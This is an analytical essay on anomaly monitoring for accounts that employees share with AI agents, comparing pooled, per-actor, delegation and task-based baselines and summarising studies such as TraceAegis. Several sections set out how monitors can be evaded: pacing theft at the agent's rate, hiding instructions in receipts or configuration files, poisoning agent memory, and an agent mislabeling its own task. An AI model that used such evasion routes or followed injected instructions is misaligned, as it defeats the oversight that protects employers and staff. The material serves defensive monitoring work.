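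A record of strong authentication can make the case against the employee look stronger than it is. In Graeber's example, the sign-in record shows that the account required strong authentication and that the check succeeded. But the details list the result as "Previously satisfied", because the token carried it over from an earlier check. The record is good evidence that the user had authenticated at some point, but it doesn't show that the user was present when the email went out.

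Booth and colleagues leave open how organizations can achieve "non-repudiation" for agents, meaning evidence that prevents someone from later denying an action, and how to connect that evidence to a human authorization. A signature made with the employee's key may prove which key approved an action, but if the agent could use the key freely, it proves little about whether the employee approved it. Asking the employee to separately approve each high-risk action, such as sending files outside the company, would produce much stronger evidence.

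The employer usually controls the logs, and the company that supplies the agent may hold the history of its session. An accused employee may have access to neither. GitHub's view of agent activity covers only the last 180 days, so a dispute that starts seven months after the activity depends on whether the employer saved a copy.

An employer can still make employees answerable for the agents they start, just as a manager may have to answer for work they delegated. The employer should announce that rule before an incident and keep it separate from the question of who acted. An employee who supervised an agent carelessly has done something different from one who stole 40 contracts, even if the same name appears in the log in both cases.

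## How should baselines be built once actions are labeled?

Once the logs show which files the employee opened and which the agent opened, the company no longer has to compare both with one norm. It can choose among four designs:

- **Pooled baseline:** one norm for the whole account, which ignores the labels.
- **Actor baselines:** one norm for the employee and another for the agent.
- **Shared model:** a single model that takes the actor as an input, along with facts such as the hour and the date.
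- **Actor baselines plus a delegation baseline:** a third norm covers how the employee uses the agent, meaning how often, when and for what.

Nobody appears to have tested these designs against each other on accounts that people and AI agents share. The comparison here relies on evidence from related problems and on arithmetic.

If the employee accesses 20 files an hour and the agent accesses 200, separate baselines set their alarm thresholds at 35 and 260 files, while a shared baseline sets the threshold at 324 for both. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* offers some evidence for separating baselines. In its simulated company, the system missed attackers who read unusually large amounts of data when their activity appeared in only one log. Adding a separate baseline for each identity, database table and hour caught 29 of 39 high-volume thefts. However, the simulation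 had ideal records, with every identity field filled in.

A shared model needs less data on each actor because it can learn common patterns from both, such as reading more contracts at the end of a quarter. But both the mean and the spread have to depend on the actor. If the model assumes a common spread, that spread is about 12 files an hour, and the alarm lines become 55 and 235. The thief can then take 20 more files an hour, and about 4% of the agent's ordinary hours raise an alarm.

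*Serial-OE* (2025), a study of detecting faulty machines by their sound, weakly supports sharing a model. Its results suggest that one model for several types of machine may tolerate contaminated training data better than a separate model for each type.

### The thief who uses the victim's agent

A thief who takes over an employee's session can ask the agent to open files instead of opening them by hand. If the agent then reads 200 files an hour from its usual folder, the log correctly labels every read as the agent's. The activity fits both actors' baselines, because the employee appears to have sent one short request and the agent has done a normal hour's work.

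A delegation baseline describes how the employee normally makes requests to the agent. Useful features include the number of requests a day, the time, the kind of task, the device that sent the request and what the employee was doing just before. Suppose the employee never makes a request after seven in the evening, but the agent runs scheduled checks overnight. Agent activity at two in the morning is then normal, but the delegation baseline can flag a new request made at that hour.

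A monitor can also check the agent's actions against the record of requests without needing a baseline. If 200 file openings carry the agent's label but no request or schedule explains them, someone may be using a stolen token.

| Attack | Pooled baseline | Actor baselines | Shared model | Actor and delegation baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief opens 150 files an hour by hand | Missed | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
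| Hidden instructions make the agent copy 300 files an hour | Missed | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Thief asks the agent for contracts at 2 a.m. | Missed | Missed | Missed | Alarm |
| Thief runs a script with the agent's stolen token, at the agent's usual pace | Missed | Missed | Missed | Alarm if no request matches |
| Thief asks the agent for one ordinary contract check in the afternoon | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

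These outcomes assume correct labels and a shared model whose spread depends on the actor. The thief in the last row goes undetected because a fourth request in a day is only one standard deviation above average. A thief who can read the employee's past conversations with the agent can easily write a request that fits the employee's usual pattern.

Delegation baselines are also built from little data. An employee who makes three requests a day produces only 30 in ten working days. Under the formula that Ghantasala and colleagues use for accounts with little history, with κ at 100, those requests would supply only 23% of the employee's delegation baseline. People's use of agents is changing quickly too. An employee who discovers that the agent can also summarize meetings may innocently go from three requests a day to ten, which is seven standard deviations above the old average.

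An odd request is therefore better treated as one piece of evidence than as an alarm. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* gives each identity a risk score *r*, which rises with every signal of weight *w* and halves every six hours:

new risk = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

An odd request with a weight of 0.4 and an unfamiliar folder with a weight of 0.5 together raise the risk from 0 to 0.7, enough to trigger an alert in that system. In one version, each signal also passes 40% of its weight to linked identities, so a warning about the agent would slightly raise the employee's risk. With false alarms limited to ten a day, this sharing raised the proportion of simulated multi-system attacks caught from 62% to 81%. A company can use the same method to keep its baselines separate and still judge the account as a whole.

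Slow attacks through an agent's memory could defeat all four designs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a malicious document that corrupts an agent's memory and influences its work weeks later, with no detectable anomaly at either point. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that build up across sessions, so it is hard to say how well any monitor would detect them.

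### How a 5% labeling error becomes 34%

On a day when the employee and the agent each work five hours, the employee opens 100 files and the agent opens 1,000. Suppose 5% of each actor's files get the wrong label:

- **Employee's baseline:** 95 of the employee's files and 50 of the agent's, so 34% of it is the agent's work.
- **Agent's baseline:** 950 of the agent's files and 5 of the employee's, so 0.5% of it is the employee's work.

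The same error rate does about 65 times as much damage to the employee's baseline, because the agent produces so many more actions. At a 1% error rate, the employee's baseline contains 99 of the employee's files and 10 of the agent's, which is still 9% contamination. In general, if *e* is the error rate and *r* is the number of agent actions for each human one,

contamination of the employee's baseline = er / (1 − e + er)

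With ten agent actions for each human one, the error rate has to stay near 0.5% to keep contamination below 5%.

An error rate of 5% is plausible, since *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites research that found about that share of wrong labels in real-world datasets. Labels taken from credentials could be much more accurate, or much less accurate if one route drops them altogether. Contamination of 34% is also above the 20% at which studies of contaminated training data typically stop, according to *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025).

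The effect of labeling errors on the alarm line depends on whether they are spread evenly or concentrated in certain hours. If the log mislabels 5% of the files in every hour, each hour of the agent's work adds about 10 files to the employee's record, and the employee's alarm line hardly moves, from 35 to about 33. But if the log mislabels one whole hour in 20, the employee's baseline contains some hours with 200 files, and the line rises to about 148, just below the 150 files the thief takes. The second pattern seems more realistic, since a missing label usually affects a whole session or route.

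Both patterns are equally bad for folder baselines. If the employee takes 1% of their files from the contract archive and the agent reads only from that archive, a 5% labeling error rate makes the archive appear to account for 35% of the employee's reading. Even a 1% error rate raises its apparent share to 10%.

The company can reduce the damage with a stricter rule that labels a file as the employee's only when the evidence is strong, because losing a few of the employee's files harms the employee's baseline much less than adding the agent's files. Suppose the rule wrongly assigns 20% of the employee's 100 files to the agent, but only 0.5% of the agent's 1,000 files to the employee. The employee's baseline then has 80 of the employee's files and 5 of the agent's, which is 6% contamination, and the agent's baseline is still 98% correct.

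### Can statistics undo the errors?

Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, worked out when it is possible to recover two clean patterns from two samples that contaminate each other. Their motivating problem came from nuclear physics, where a detector for neutrons also picks up gamma rays and a pure sample of either is very hard to get. In the terms of the shared account, if *c* is the agent's share of the employee's baseline and *k* is the employee's share of the agent's,

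employee's baseline = (1 − c) × employee + c × agent

agent's baseline = (1 − k) × agent + k × employee

They proved that the clean patterns can be recovered, with enough data, under two conditions. First, *c* and *k* must add up to less than 1, which holds easily here (0.34 + 0.005). Second, neither actor's behavior can be a mixture that includes the other's.

The folders in this example don't meet that second condition. The agent reads only the archive, and the employee sometimes reads it too, so the employee's activity includes a small amount of the agent's pattern. The method would treat all the archive files in the employee's baseline as labeling errors and estimate that the employee never reads the archive. The employee's next legitimate visit to it would then look new.

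Blanchard and colleagues also assume that labeling errors occur at random, whatever the action. An agent that loses its label whenever it uses the command line doesn't fit that assumption, because its command-line work probably differs from its other work. Correcting the baseline afterward may help, but fixing the route that drops the labels would help more.

### Leaving out doubtful actions

Some labels deserve more confidence than others. *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that a connection to an AI service shows that a program communicates with a model, but not whether the program is a chat window or an agent. An agent label is more convincing if the program also opened files or ran commands at the time.

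Take the 145 files labeled as the employee's when the error rate is 5%. Suppose 85 of them come with strong evidence, and only one of those is really the agent's. The other 60 date from times when the agent was also running, and 49 of them are the agent's. The company can count those doubtful files in several ways:

| Treatment of the 60 doubtful files | Employee's files in the baseline | Agent's files in the baseline | Agent's share |
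|---|---|---|---|
| Count each one fully | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| Count each one as half a file | 89.5 | 25.5 | 22% |
| Weight each one by its 18% chance of being the employee's | 86 | 10 | 10% |
| Leave them all out | 84 | 1 | 1% |

Leaving out doubtful files gives by far the cleanest baseline and removes only 11 of the employee's 95 files. But all 11 come from times when the employee and the agent were both busy, so the baseline describes the employee working alone. If the agent runs in the background all day, leaving out doubtful files could remove nearly everything, and weighting them would be better.

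The monitor still has to check the files it leaves out of the baseline. Otherwise, a thief whose actions are hard to label could escape detection. Applying the employee's limit of 35 files an hour to files with uncertain labels is safer, but it produces false alarms whenever the agent loses its label.

Researchers have tried similar treatments on data with no labels. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, had a detector flag likely anomalies in its training data during training. One version used the flagged examples as examples of abnormal data, and another treated each as half normal and half abnormal. Their approach did better than removing the flagged examples, and the half-and-half version sometimes did best. The approach needs an estimate of how much of the data is contaminated. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised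 Anomaly Detection* (2026) avoids the need for this estimate by training a model to reproduce each data point and removing points that it reproduces in unusual ways early in training.

These methods treat the rarer behavior as the contamination, which is a bad assumption for the shared account. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, warns that many methods for handling wrong labels may discard most of the smaller class when class sizes are very unequal. The employee took only 100 of the account's 1,100 actions that day, so automatically cleaning the combined record might well remove the employee's actions and keep the agent's.

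### Agents with no history

Splitting a baseline leaves less data for each part. If the company learns the agent's alarm line from five hours of work, the line will typically be off by more than 20 files an hour. After 50 hours, the typical error is about 7. That is tolerable for one agent, but if the company built a separate baseline for every combination of agent, folder and hour of the day, many would have almost no data.

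Some agents never build up a history. Pogorelec reports a security chief's example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A team might see the network traffic but struggle to tell which agent produced it, especially if someone created the agent for a single job.

The natural remedy is to draw on how the same agent behaves for other users. Ghantasala and colleagues already build baselines for categories such as marketing staff, the users of one service or a sales team's devices, and "contract-checking agents" could be another. A new agent's baseline would start as the average for its category and gradually shift to the agent's own record.

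This formula can give an agent's own record too much weight too soon. With κ at 100, an account's own record makes up half the baseline after 100 events. A person who opens 20 files an hour reaches that point in five hours, but an agent reaches it in half an hour. If hidden instructions hijacked a new agent on its first job, the hijacked behavior would make up half its baseline within 30 minutes. Counting sessions or days instead of events would prevent this. It is also statistically sounder, because 100 files from one job are much weaker evidence of an agent's normal behavior than 100 files from 20 jobs.

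Borrowing can also fail when all copies of an agent go wrong together. Suppose 40 employees use the same agent, and a faulty or malicious update makes every copy open 300 files an hour instead of 200. The group's median also rises to 300, so each copy looks normal compared with the others, even though it is 5 standard deviations above its own past average. A monitor should therefore make both comparisons and keep a record of the group's norm from before the update.

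The company could also update ten of the 40 copies first. The other 30 would keep the median at 200, so the ten would stand out. Monitors built for people have needed this precaution less because human colleagues seldom all change their habits at once.

### When the model behind the agent changes

An agent's baseline can go out of date overnight, because its supplier can replace the underlying model. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared ten coding agents on a standard set of software problems. With the same scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools), Claude 3.7 averaged 33.6 steps per problem and Claude 4 averaged 64.8. Both models are old by now, but a similar increase in the contract-checking agent's steps would probably set off alarms on the first day after the switch.

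Changing the scaffold can matter as much. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, trained software to recognize which of six models was browsing a website, using only clicks, scrolling, typing and timing. When they trained and tested it on the same scaffold, it scored 0.80 to 0.83, compared with about 0.17 for guessing. When they tested it on a different scaffold, the score fell to 0.10 to 0.21. Training on both scaffolds brought it back to 0.74 to 0.81.

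Recognizing a model is a different task from detecting a theft, but the result suggests an agent's name alone is a poor way to choose its baseline. The company should also record the model and the scaffold. A shared monitoring model could take both as inputs, and the recovery after training on both scaffolds suggests this might work quite well.

The effect of changing an agent's model or setup is hard to predict. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three models the same role description, memories and rules, then pressed them to break workplace policy. Across 5,760 runs, two of the three possible model swaps changed how often the agent complied, by 2.5 and 3.3 percentage points. These differences are small, and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons, but restarting the same model produced no significant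 change. Adding the role description and memories raised one model's compliance by 5.8 percentage points and barely changed it for the other two.

All three models had promised strong compliance in every run, so a company will learn very little by asking its agent whether it still follows the rules.

A provider can also change a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. By the second test, the model's mix of harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had flipped. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a smaller case: a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced change by the provider, though a single failure could also be ordinary variation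 in the model's output.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes the strictest response. When a new model version arrives, the company suspends the agent, discards its baseline, builds a new one during testing and lets the agent back only if it passes. That is reasonable for an agent that can move money, but the risk from one that checks contracts may not justify stopping it at every release.

An easier option is to run the agent's new version on 50 old contracts in a test account and use the results as a starting baseline. Repeating a few fixed tasks every day would help reveal unannounced changes. If each actor has a separate baseline, at least the employee's remains usable after the change, whereas a pooled baseline would have to be rebuilt for both.

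### What vendors say their products do

Demand for agent monitoring is strong. In the Abnormal AI survey that Pogorelec describes, 43% of respondents said agents would get their organization's largest investment in behavioral monitoring over the next two years. Several vendors already sell products that they say cover agents and people together.

Chelmo (2026), in *What's New in New-Scale April 2026*, writes that Exabeam's Agent Behavior Analytics product builds "unified behavior profiles" for users and the agents that act for them, from signals such as request volumes and the tools an agent uses. Some of this resembles a delegation baseline, because the product tracks how people invoke agents. In one of Chelmo's examples, a user who normally sends short prompts suddenly uploads a large dataset to an AI assistant. Chelmo also claims "five times more analytical coverage" but doesn't explain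 what Exabeam counted.

The word "unified" could describe two linked baselines or a single pooled one, and a buyer should ask which, because the difference is large, as the alarm lines of 35 and 324 files show. In the TechRadar opinion piece *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an Exabeam executive argues that agents need their own baselines and that these may change at any time. The argument is sound, but if the norm may change at any time, an analyst has little basis for calling something abnormal.

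In June, Exabeam added a product that checks an agent's security and governance before a company deploys it, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Exabeam Introduces Agent Behavior Verification to Strengthen AI Agent Security Before Deployment* (2026). The checks could help with agents that have no history, though checking an agent against policy is different from learning how it normally behaves.

Securonix says it looks for abnormal agent behavior and suspicious interactions between people and agents. Lagonsin reports that Abnormal AI's agent product builds on a platform that analyzes activity across users, identities and systems. In *AEBA*, Hunt concedes that a departure from the norm may be "simply a legitimate change in the way an agent is being used."

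None of these descriptions includes a detection rate or a false alarm rate, and no independent test of the products on shared accounts appears to be public. A buyer could run a small test in which a volunteer uses an agent normally for a month. A tester would then use the volunteer's session to open 150 files an hour by hand and, on another night, to ask the agent for contracts at two in the morning. The buyer would also need to count false alarms during the month of normal use, because a product that flags everything would detect both simulated attacks.

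### When one baseline is enough

Separate baselines are only as good as their labels. If the labels were pure guesses, each baseline would receive 50 of the employee's files and 500 of the agent's. Both would then be copies of the pooled baseline, each made from half the data. Blanchard and colleagues' first condition also fails at this point, because the two contamination rates add up to exactly 1.

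In this example, splitting helps with file counts unless the labels are very bad. With one hour in 20 mislabeled, the employee's alarm line is 148, which is much too high, but a pooled line would be about 383 if the two actors work equal hours. The greater danger is that a team trusts the split too much and stops looking for a thief among the actions labeled as the agent's.

A company with poor labels can still avoid using a single average as its baseline. *Skynet* (2026) models the normal work of AI agents as several clusters and reports high recall with fewer than 1% false alarms on three public benchmarks. Those benchmarks contain agents' workflows, not accounts that agents share with people. On a shared account, a thief who worked at the agent's pace could still go undetected by falling within the agent's cluster, as with the two-peak model.

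Pooling also makes sense when the actors behave alike. For the slower agent described earlier, which opened 28 files an hour, separate baselines may not help enough to justify the work of labeling every action.

Sometimes a monitor needs the total for both actors. A bank that wants to keep anyone from emptying an account needs to know how much money is leaving, whoever started the payments. A total can also reveal a theft that separate baselines miss. Suppose a thief opens 34 files by hand and has the agent open 255 in the same hour. Both counts are just under their own alarm lines of 35 and 260, but the total of 289 is above the combined alarm line, which is about 282 for hours when both actors work. A company can run this check alongside the separate baselines, and it needs the labels only to know that both actors were working.

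## Does a profile of the task work better than a profile of the actor?

Suppose the employee now asks the contract-checking agent to prepare the monthly expense report as well. The agent's own baseline comes from months of reading contracts, so it is of little use for judging the new job. A task profile instead describes the steps, tools, data and volumes that one kind of task normally involves, whoever performs it. For the expense report, it might look like this (the figures are invented):

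| Feature | Normal for the monthly expense report |
|---|---|
| Systems | Receipts folder, company card statement, expense system, email |
| Order of steps | Collect receipts, match them to the statement, fill in the report, send it |
| Data volume | 60 files on average, with a standard deviation of 5 |
| Recipient | The finance manager |
| Duration | About 20 minutes for the agent, or three hours for the employee |

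If the agent opens 40 contracts halfway through the expense report, a monitor that uses the agent's own baseline raises no alarm. The agent works in the contract archive every day, and 100 files is far below its limit of 260 an hour. A monitor that uses the task profile raises an alarm because an expense report doesn't involve the archive, and 100 files is above the task's limit of 75, which is three standard deviations above its average.

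Conversely, when the agent opens the card statement for the first time, a novelty check against the agent's history flags the file, even though preparing the report requires it.

Counting files per task also helps on a shared account. The employee takes three hours to open 60 receipts and the agent takes 18 minutes, but the total is the same. A limit of 75 files for the whole task therefore works even if the log doesn't show which of them opened each file.

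However, a task profile requires knowing which files belong to the task, and much of what an employee does by hand isn't part of any recorded task. If a thief browses folders in the employee's session, no task profile covers that activity, so the company still needs a baseline of the employee's normal behavior to catch it.

One employee prepares only 12 monthly reports a year, but a company can learn the task from everyone who does it. *BPI Challenge 2020*, a public dataset, covers two years of travel expense claims at a university. An employee submits a claim, which goes to the travel administration, then the budget owner, then the supervisor. If the budget owner is also the supervisor, that person approves the claim once, and some claims also need a director's approval. The data for domestic trips (van Dongen, 2020) has 10,500 claims and 56,437 events, or just over five per claim. That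 is plenty for learning the order of approvals, but it wouldn't show how an agent gathers receipts.

### How TraceAegis learns a job

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that learns the normal steps of a job from an agent's past runs. It works from a log of the agent's tool calls, with their inputs, outputs and order, and doesn't need the agent's instructions or reasoning.

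One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up which symptom keywords the system accepts, asks a triage tool which departments suit the patient, and fetches a checklist from each department. TraceAegis learns this job and checks new runs as follows:

1. It gives each tool a level, based on how early the tool appears in past runs. The keyword lookup is on level 1 and the triage tool on level 2.
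2. If two tools appear in either order, it puts them on the same level. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort may get the orthopedics checklist before or after the psychiatry one, so the department tools share level 3.
3. It splits each run into short chains, such as keywords → triage → orthopedics and keywords → triage → psychiatry.
4. A language model turns each chain into a rule, such as "knee pain leads to orthopedics", and merges similar rules, so that knee or arm pain leads to orthopedics.
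5. TraceAegis splits each new run in the same way and checks whether every chain has appeared before. If so, a language model checks whether the conditions in the rules hold. TraceAegis flags any run that fails either check.

An agent that fetches a checklist before using the triage tool fails the order check. An agent that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes the order check but fails the conditions check.

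The second test agent files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, Liu and colleagues collected 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half the abnormal runs followed new, malicious sequences of steps, and the other half followed familiar sequences but with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

They compared TraceAegis with the same language models judging runs on their own. They don't report false alarm rates, but their other figures imply a test with 300 normal runs and the rates below, which are for the two models that did best:

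| Agent and language model | Abnormal runs caught: model alone | Abnormal runs caught: TraceAegis | False alarms: model alone | False alarms: TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, GPT-OSS-120B | 78% | 97% | 2% | 8% |
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 96% | 5% | 3% |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 49% | 93% | 2% | 6% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 93% | 4% | 7% |

TraceAegis caught many more abnormal runs, but in three of the four cases it also raised more false alarms. With the weakest model, it flagged 36% of the normal clinic runs. The largest gain was on purchase requests that followed a familiar sequence but had the wrong content. GPT-OSS-120B caught 13 of those 150 on its own and 130 with TraceAegis.

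Half the runs in this test were abnormal. If only one run in 1,000 were abnormal, a detector that caught 96% of attacks with a 3% false alarm rate would be correct in about one of every 32 alarms.

Splitting runs into chains mattered most. Without it, the F1 score with GPT-OSS-120B on the clinic agent fell from 0.95 to 0.50. Removing only the rules about conditions lowered the score to 0.89. One reason is that a patient with three complaints produces one long run, and the rules learned from whole runs mixed up the symptoms for different departments.

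Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities at a technology company. In one attack, the company's testers hid instructions in a configuration file, and the agent wrote its final report before checking how the code ran. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 runs with altered steps. The results don't include the number of normal runs it flagged there.

Two of TraceAegis's design choices could cause problems on a real account. Its check on conditions passes if at least one item in each set matches, even if there are extra items, so an expense report sent to both the finance manager and an outside address might pass. TraceAegis also never drops a relationship it has learned, so if an attack gets into the training runs, the attack's order of steps stays acceptable.

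A bigger limitation for this question is that each test agent had only one job, so a profile of the clinic agent would be nearly the same as a profile of its task. The experiment shows that learning the structure of a job helps, but not whether a task profile works better than an agent profile. Nobody appears to have compared the two on an agent with several jobs.

### When there are many ways to do the job

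Auditors have used process mining for years to compare people's work with a model of the task. One branch, conformance checking, compares the steps in an event log with a model of how the process should run, as the literature review *Conformance checking* (2020) explains. Many detectors use the resulting "fitness" score to find anomalies, according to *Control-flow anomaly detection by process mining-based feature extraction and dimensionality reduction* (2025). A score of 1 means that a case fits the model perfectly. In the university's process, a claim that reached the supervisor before the travel administration would score less than 1. The method also shows where the case departed from the model, so an analyst can see why it was flagged.

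A strict model flags a lot of honest work. *RapidProM* (2017), which describes a process-mining tool, includes a case study in which 20,534 cases lacked an activity that the model required. When so many cases depart from a model, most likely the model is wrong or people routinely skip the step.

A loose model has the opposite problem, because it accepts attacks as normal. *Can process mining help in anomaly-based intrusion detection?* (2022) describes a model learned from 20,000 cases of normal network traffic. Every category of attack got a perfect score of 1, the same as normal traffic, because the normal cases varied so much that the model ruled out almost nothing. The researchers concluded that how often one step follows another is probably more useful than whether it ever does.

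TraceAegis tries to avoid both problems by fixing the order of the main stages and leaving the order within each stage free. This suits the clinic agent, which follows a set workflow. If an agent chose a new route every time, more and more tools would end up in the same stage, and the order check would rule out fewer sequences of tool calls.

The order of steps is also only part of the task. The review of conformance checking found a need for additional techniques that check more than order. If an agent collected the receipts, matched them, filled in the report and sent it to a stranger, the steps would still be in the correct order.

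*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) instead gives each task a security policy that rules out certain behavior but lets the agent choose how to do the task. A policy for the expense report might forbid sending anything outside the company, but let the agent match receipts in any order. An unusual method then causes no false alarm. The disadvantage is that the policy has to cover in advance whatever could go wrong.

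### Jobs with no history

Many requests to an agent are new, and a monitor can't learn the normal steps of a job that it has never observed. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much this matters. The detectors in this experiment learned from examples of both normal and attacked sessions, across 80 tasks that involved calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. One version used only metadata, such as which tools the agent called and how long the responses were. Another used the content of the calls and responses. The scores are on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

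| Information used | Tasks that also appeared in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

On new tasks, the metadata detector did only slightly better than guessing. Zavrak attributes this to the detector memorizing which tools went with which task instead of learning what an attack looks like. Reading the content improved detection a great deal, but it required giving the monitor access to everything in the files.

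The scores may overstate how well both detectors work. The normal sessions came from eight language models, while the attacked ones all came from a single model, so the detectors could have partly learned to recognize that model. They also evaluated each session only after it had ended, too late to stop an email from being sent.

For a job with no history, a system can derive limits from the user's request. In *ToolFence* (2026), a language model reads the authenticated request and a list of tools, then writes the smallest set of permissions the job needs. Any action that changes something must have explicit support in the request. *DRIFT* (2025) derives the shortest sequence of functions for the task and a checklist for their inputs. *ActGov* (2026) also starts from the minimum permissions for the task, then checks the context of each call. For example, an email address may be acceptable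 if the user typed it, but not if it was copied from an untrusted email.

For the request "prepare my September expense report and send it to the finance manager", these methods could allow the agent to read the receipts and the card statement and send one email, without using any record of earlier reports. *ToolFence* sets its limits before the agent reads any outside content, so instructions hidden in a receipt cannot widen them.

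Some details are missing from the request, such as the finance manager's address. *TraceGrant* (2026) lets the agent take these details from outside data, but that data can't authorize actions. For example, the agent can look up the address in the company directory, but it can't treat a receipt as authorization for a payment.

A task profile is harder to write when the request is vague. "Sort out my expenses" could mean collecting receipts, disputing a charge or paying a bill. Limits broad enough to allow all three would offer little protection, but narrow ones would stop the agent from doing useful work. *ClawGuard* (2026) writes lists of permitted websites, files and tools from the task description, and asks the user to approve an action when it isn't clear that the task requires it. Asking is sensible for an occasional doubtful step, but a user who gets 20 such questions a day may start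 approving them without reading them.

### A harmful job that looks ordinary

Limits based on the request work only if the request is legitimate. Suppose a thief in the employee's session asks the agent to send the expense report to a private address. The request names that address, so the limits allow it. Authentication shows only that the request came through the employee's account.

A profile learned from past reports would flag the address, because every earlier report went to the finance manager. But it would also flag an honest request to send the report to a deputy while the finance manager is away. The table compares the methods, assuming that the agent's own baseline covers only folders and hourly file counts:

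| What happens | Agent's own baseline | Profile learned from past reports | Limits from the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent opens 40 contracts during the report | No alarm | Alarm | Blocked |
| Agent opens the card statement for the first time | False alarm | No alarm | Allowed |
| Text hidden in a receipt tells the agent to email an outsider | No alarm | Alarm | Blocked |
| Employee asks the agent to send the report to a deputy | No alarm | False alarm | Allowed |
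| Thief asks the agent to send the report to a private address | No alarm | Alarm | Allowed |
| Thief asks for an ordinary report and reads it in the session | Depends on the agent's history | No alarm | Allowed |

A company can combine the two kinds of task limit by restricting the agent to what the request calls for and checking the request against past reports. If the recipient is new, the system could ask the employee to confirm the recipient on a separate device, which the thief probably doesn't have.

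The thief in the last row is much harder to stop because an ordinary expense report already contains things worth stealing. A check on the task works only when the harm involves actions outside the task, as it did with the simulated payments that went beyond an agent's permitted scope.

Thieves can also spread the harm over several tasks. Chu points out in the survey of agent security mentioned earlier that authorized actions can combine to cause harm even when none is harmful alone. On Monday, a thief could ask the agent for a spreadsheet of colleagues' bank details, supposedly for reimbursements. On Thursday, the thief could ask it to share a folder of spreadsheets with a contractor. If the company often handles both kinds of request, each one matches the profile for its task.

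*ToolGuardian* (2026) tests a simpler version of this problem. Its 20 scenarios include single actions checked against a task profile, and workflows in which plausible actions become unsafe together. The researchers found that accurate decisions required reasoning about the task and the combination of actions, not just detailed descriptions of the tools. To catch the thief's two requests, a monitor would have to keep tracking the bank details for three days after the first task had finished.

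### Looking for a reason in other records

Hospitals have a similar problem with their own staff. They let many employees open any patient's record because refusing access in an emergency could be dangerous. They then look for misuse afterward. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) checked whether a hospital's other data contained a reason for each access. For example, a patient's appointment with a doctor explains why that doctor opened the patient's record, and it can also explain why a nurse who works with the doctor opened it.

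One study used a week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. A few simple explanations covered 90% of the accesses, but mostly because one of them was that the same person had opened the record before. Appointments, visits and documents explained only 11% of first accesses, because they usually name the main doctor and not the nurses.

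Fabbri and LeFevre grouped staff who had opened the same patients' records during the first six days. Explanations that used these groups covered more than 94% of all accesses on the seventh day.

To test whether the explanations were too broad, they added an equal number of fake accesses that paired staff with patients at random. With their preferred grouping, more than 90% of the first accesses that got an explanation were real. This is a fairly easy test, because snooping isn't random. An employee is more likely to look up a colleague being treated on the same ward than a random patient, and a plausible reason for that access is easy to find.

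Accepting an earlier access as the explanation for a later one is also risky, because anyone who snoops once then has an explanation for doing it again. A company that adapted this method for agents should not accept "the agent opened this folder last month" as a reason.

The unexplained accesses were not necessarily suspicious either. Many came from staff who work all over the hospital, such as anesthesiologists and the nurses who help with intravenous lines. If 6% of the week's accesses had no explanation, the hospital would have about 270,000 to investigate. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026), a review, lists limited context in the logs as one of the main gaps in this early research.

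The method is promising for shared accounts because it doesn't depend on who acted. If the finance system shows that a report is due and 60 claims are open, either the employee or the agent would have a reason to open 60 receipts, but nothing in that system shows a reason to open the 40 contracts.

### Who writes the task label?

A monitor has to identify the task before it can choose a profile. GitHub records a session ID that groups an agent's actions but doesn't show what kind of work they belong to. If the monitor relies on the agent to name its task, a hijacked agent could label its copying as a contract check, and the monitor would compare the copying with the wrong profile.

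Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi argue in *Internal Auditing and Process Mining* that event logs are valuable to auditors mainly because a system records them automatically and independently of the person under audit. A task label does not have that advantage if the agent writes it.

In *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, Alassia, Benítez and colleagues studied 20.5 million accesses at a Buenos Aires hospital between July 2013 and June 2014. The hospital's rules accepted 85% of them automatically. For the rest, a window prompted staff to explain the access by choosing a reason or typing their own, and 52% of the typed reasons were nonsense or unclear acronyms.

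Staff typed far fewer reasons in the second half of the year. Alassia and colleagues suspect that many had switched to "patient under my care", an option that took two clicks and that the hospital didn't verify. Users could easily click through *ClawGuard*'s approval requests in the same way.

An agent has no reason to avoid typing, so it would probably give a clear and plausible reason every time. Its labels could therefore be worse evidence than the hospital's, because a nonsense entry at least shows that nobody gave a real answer.

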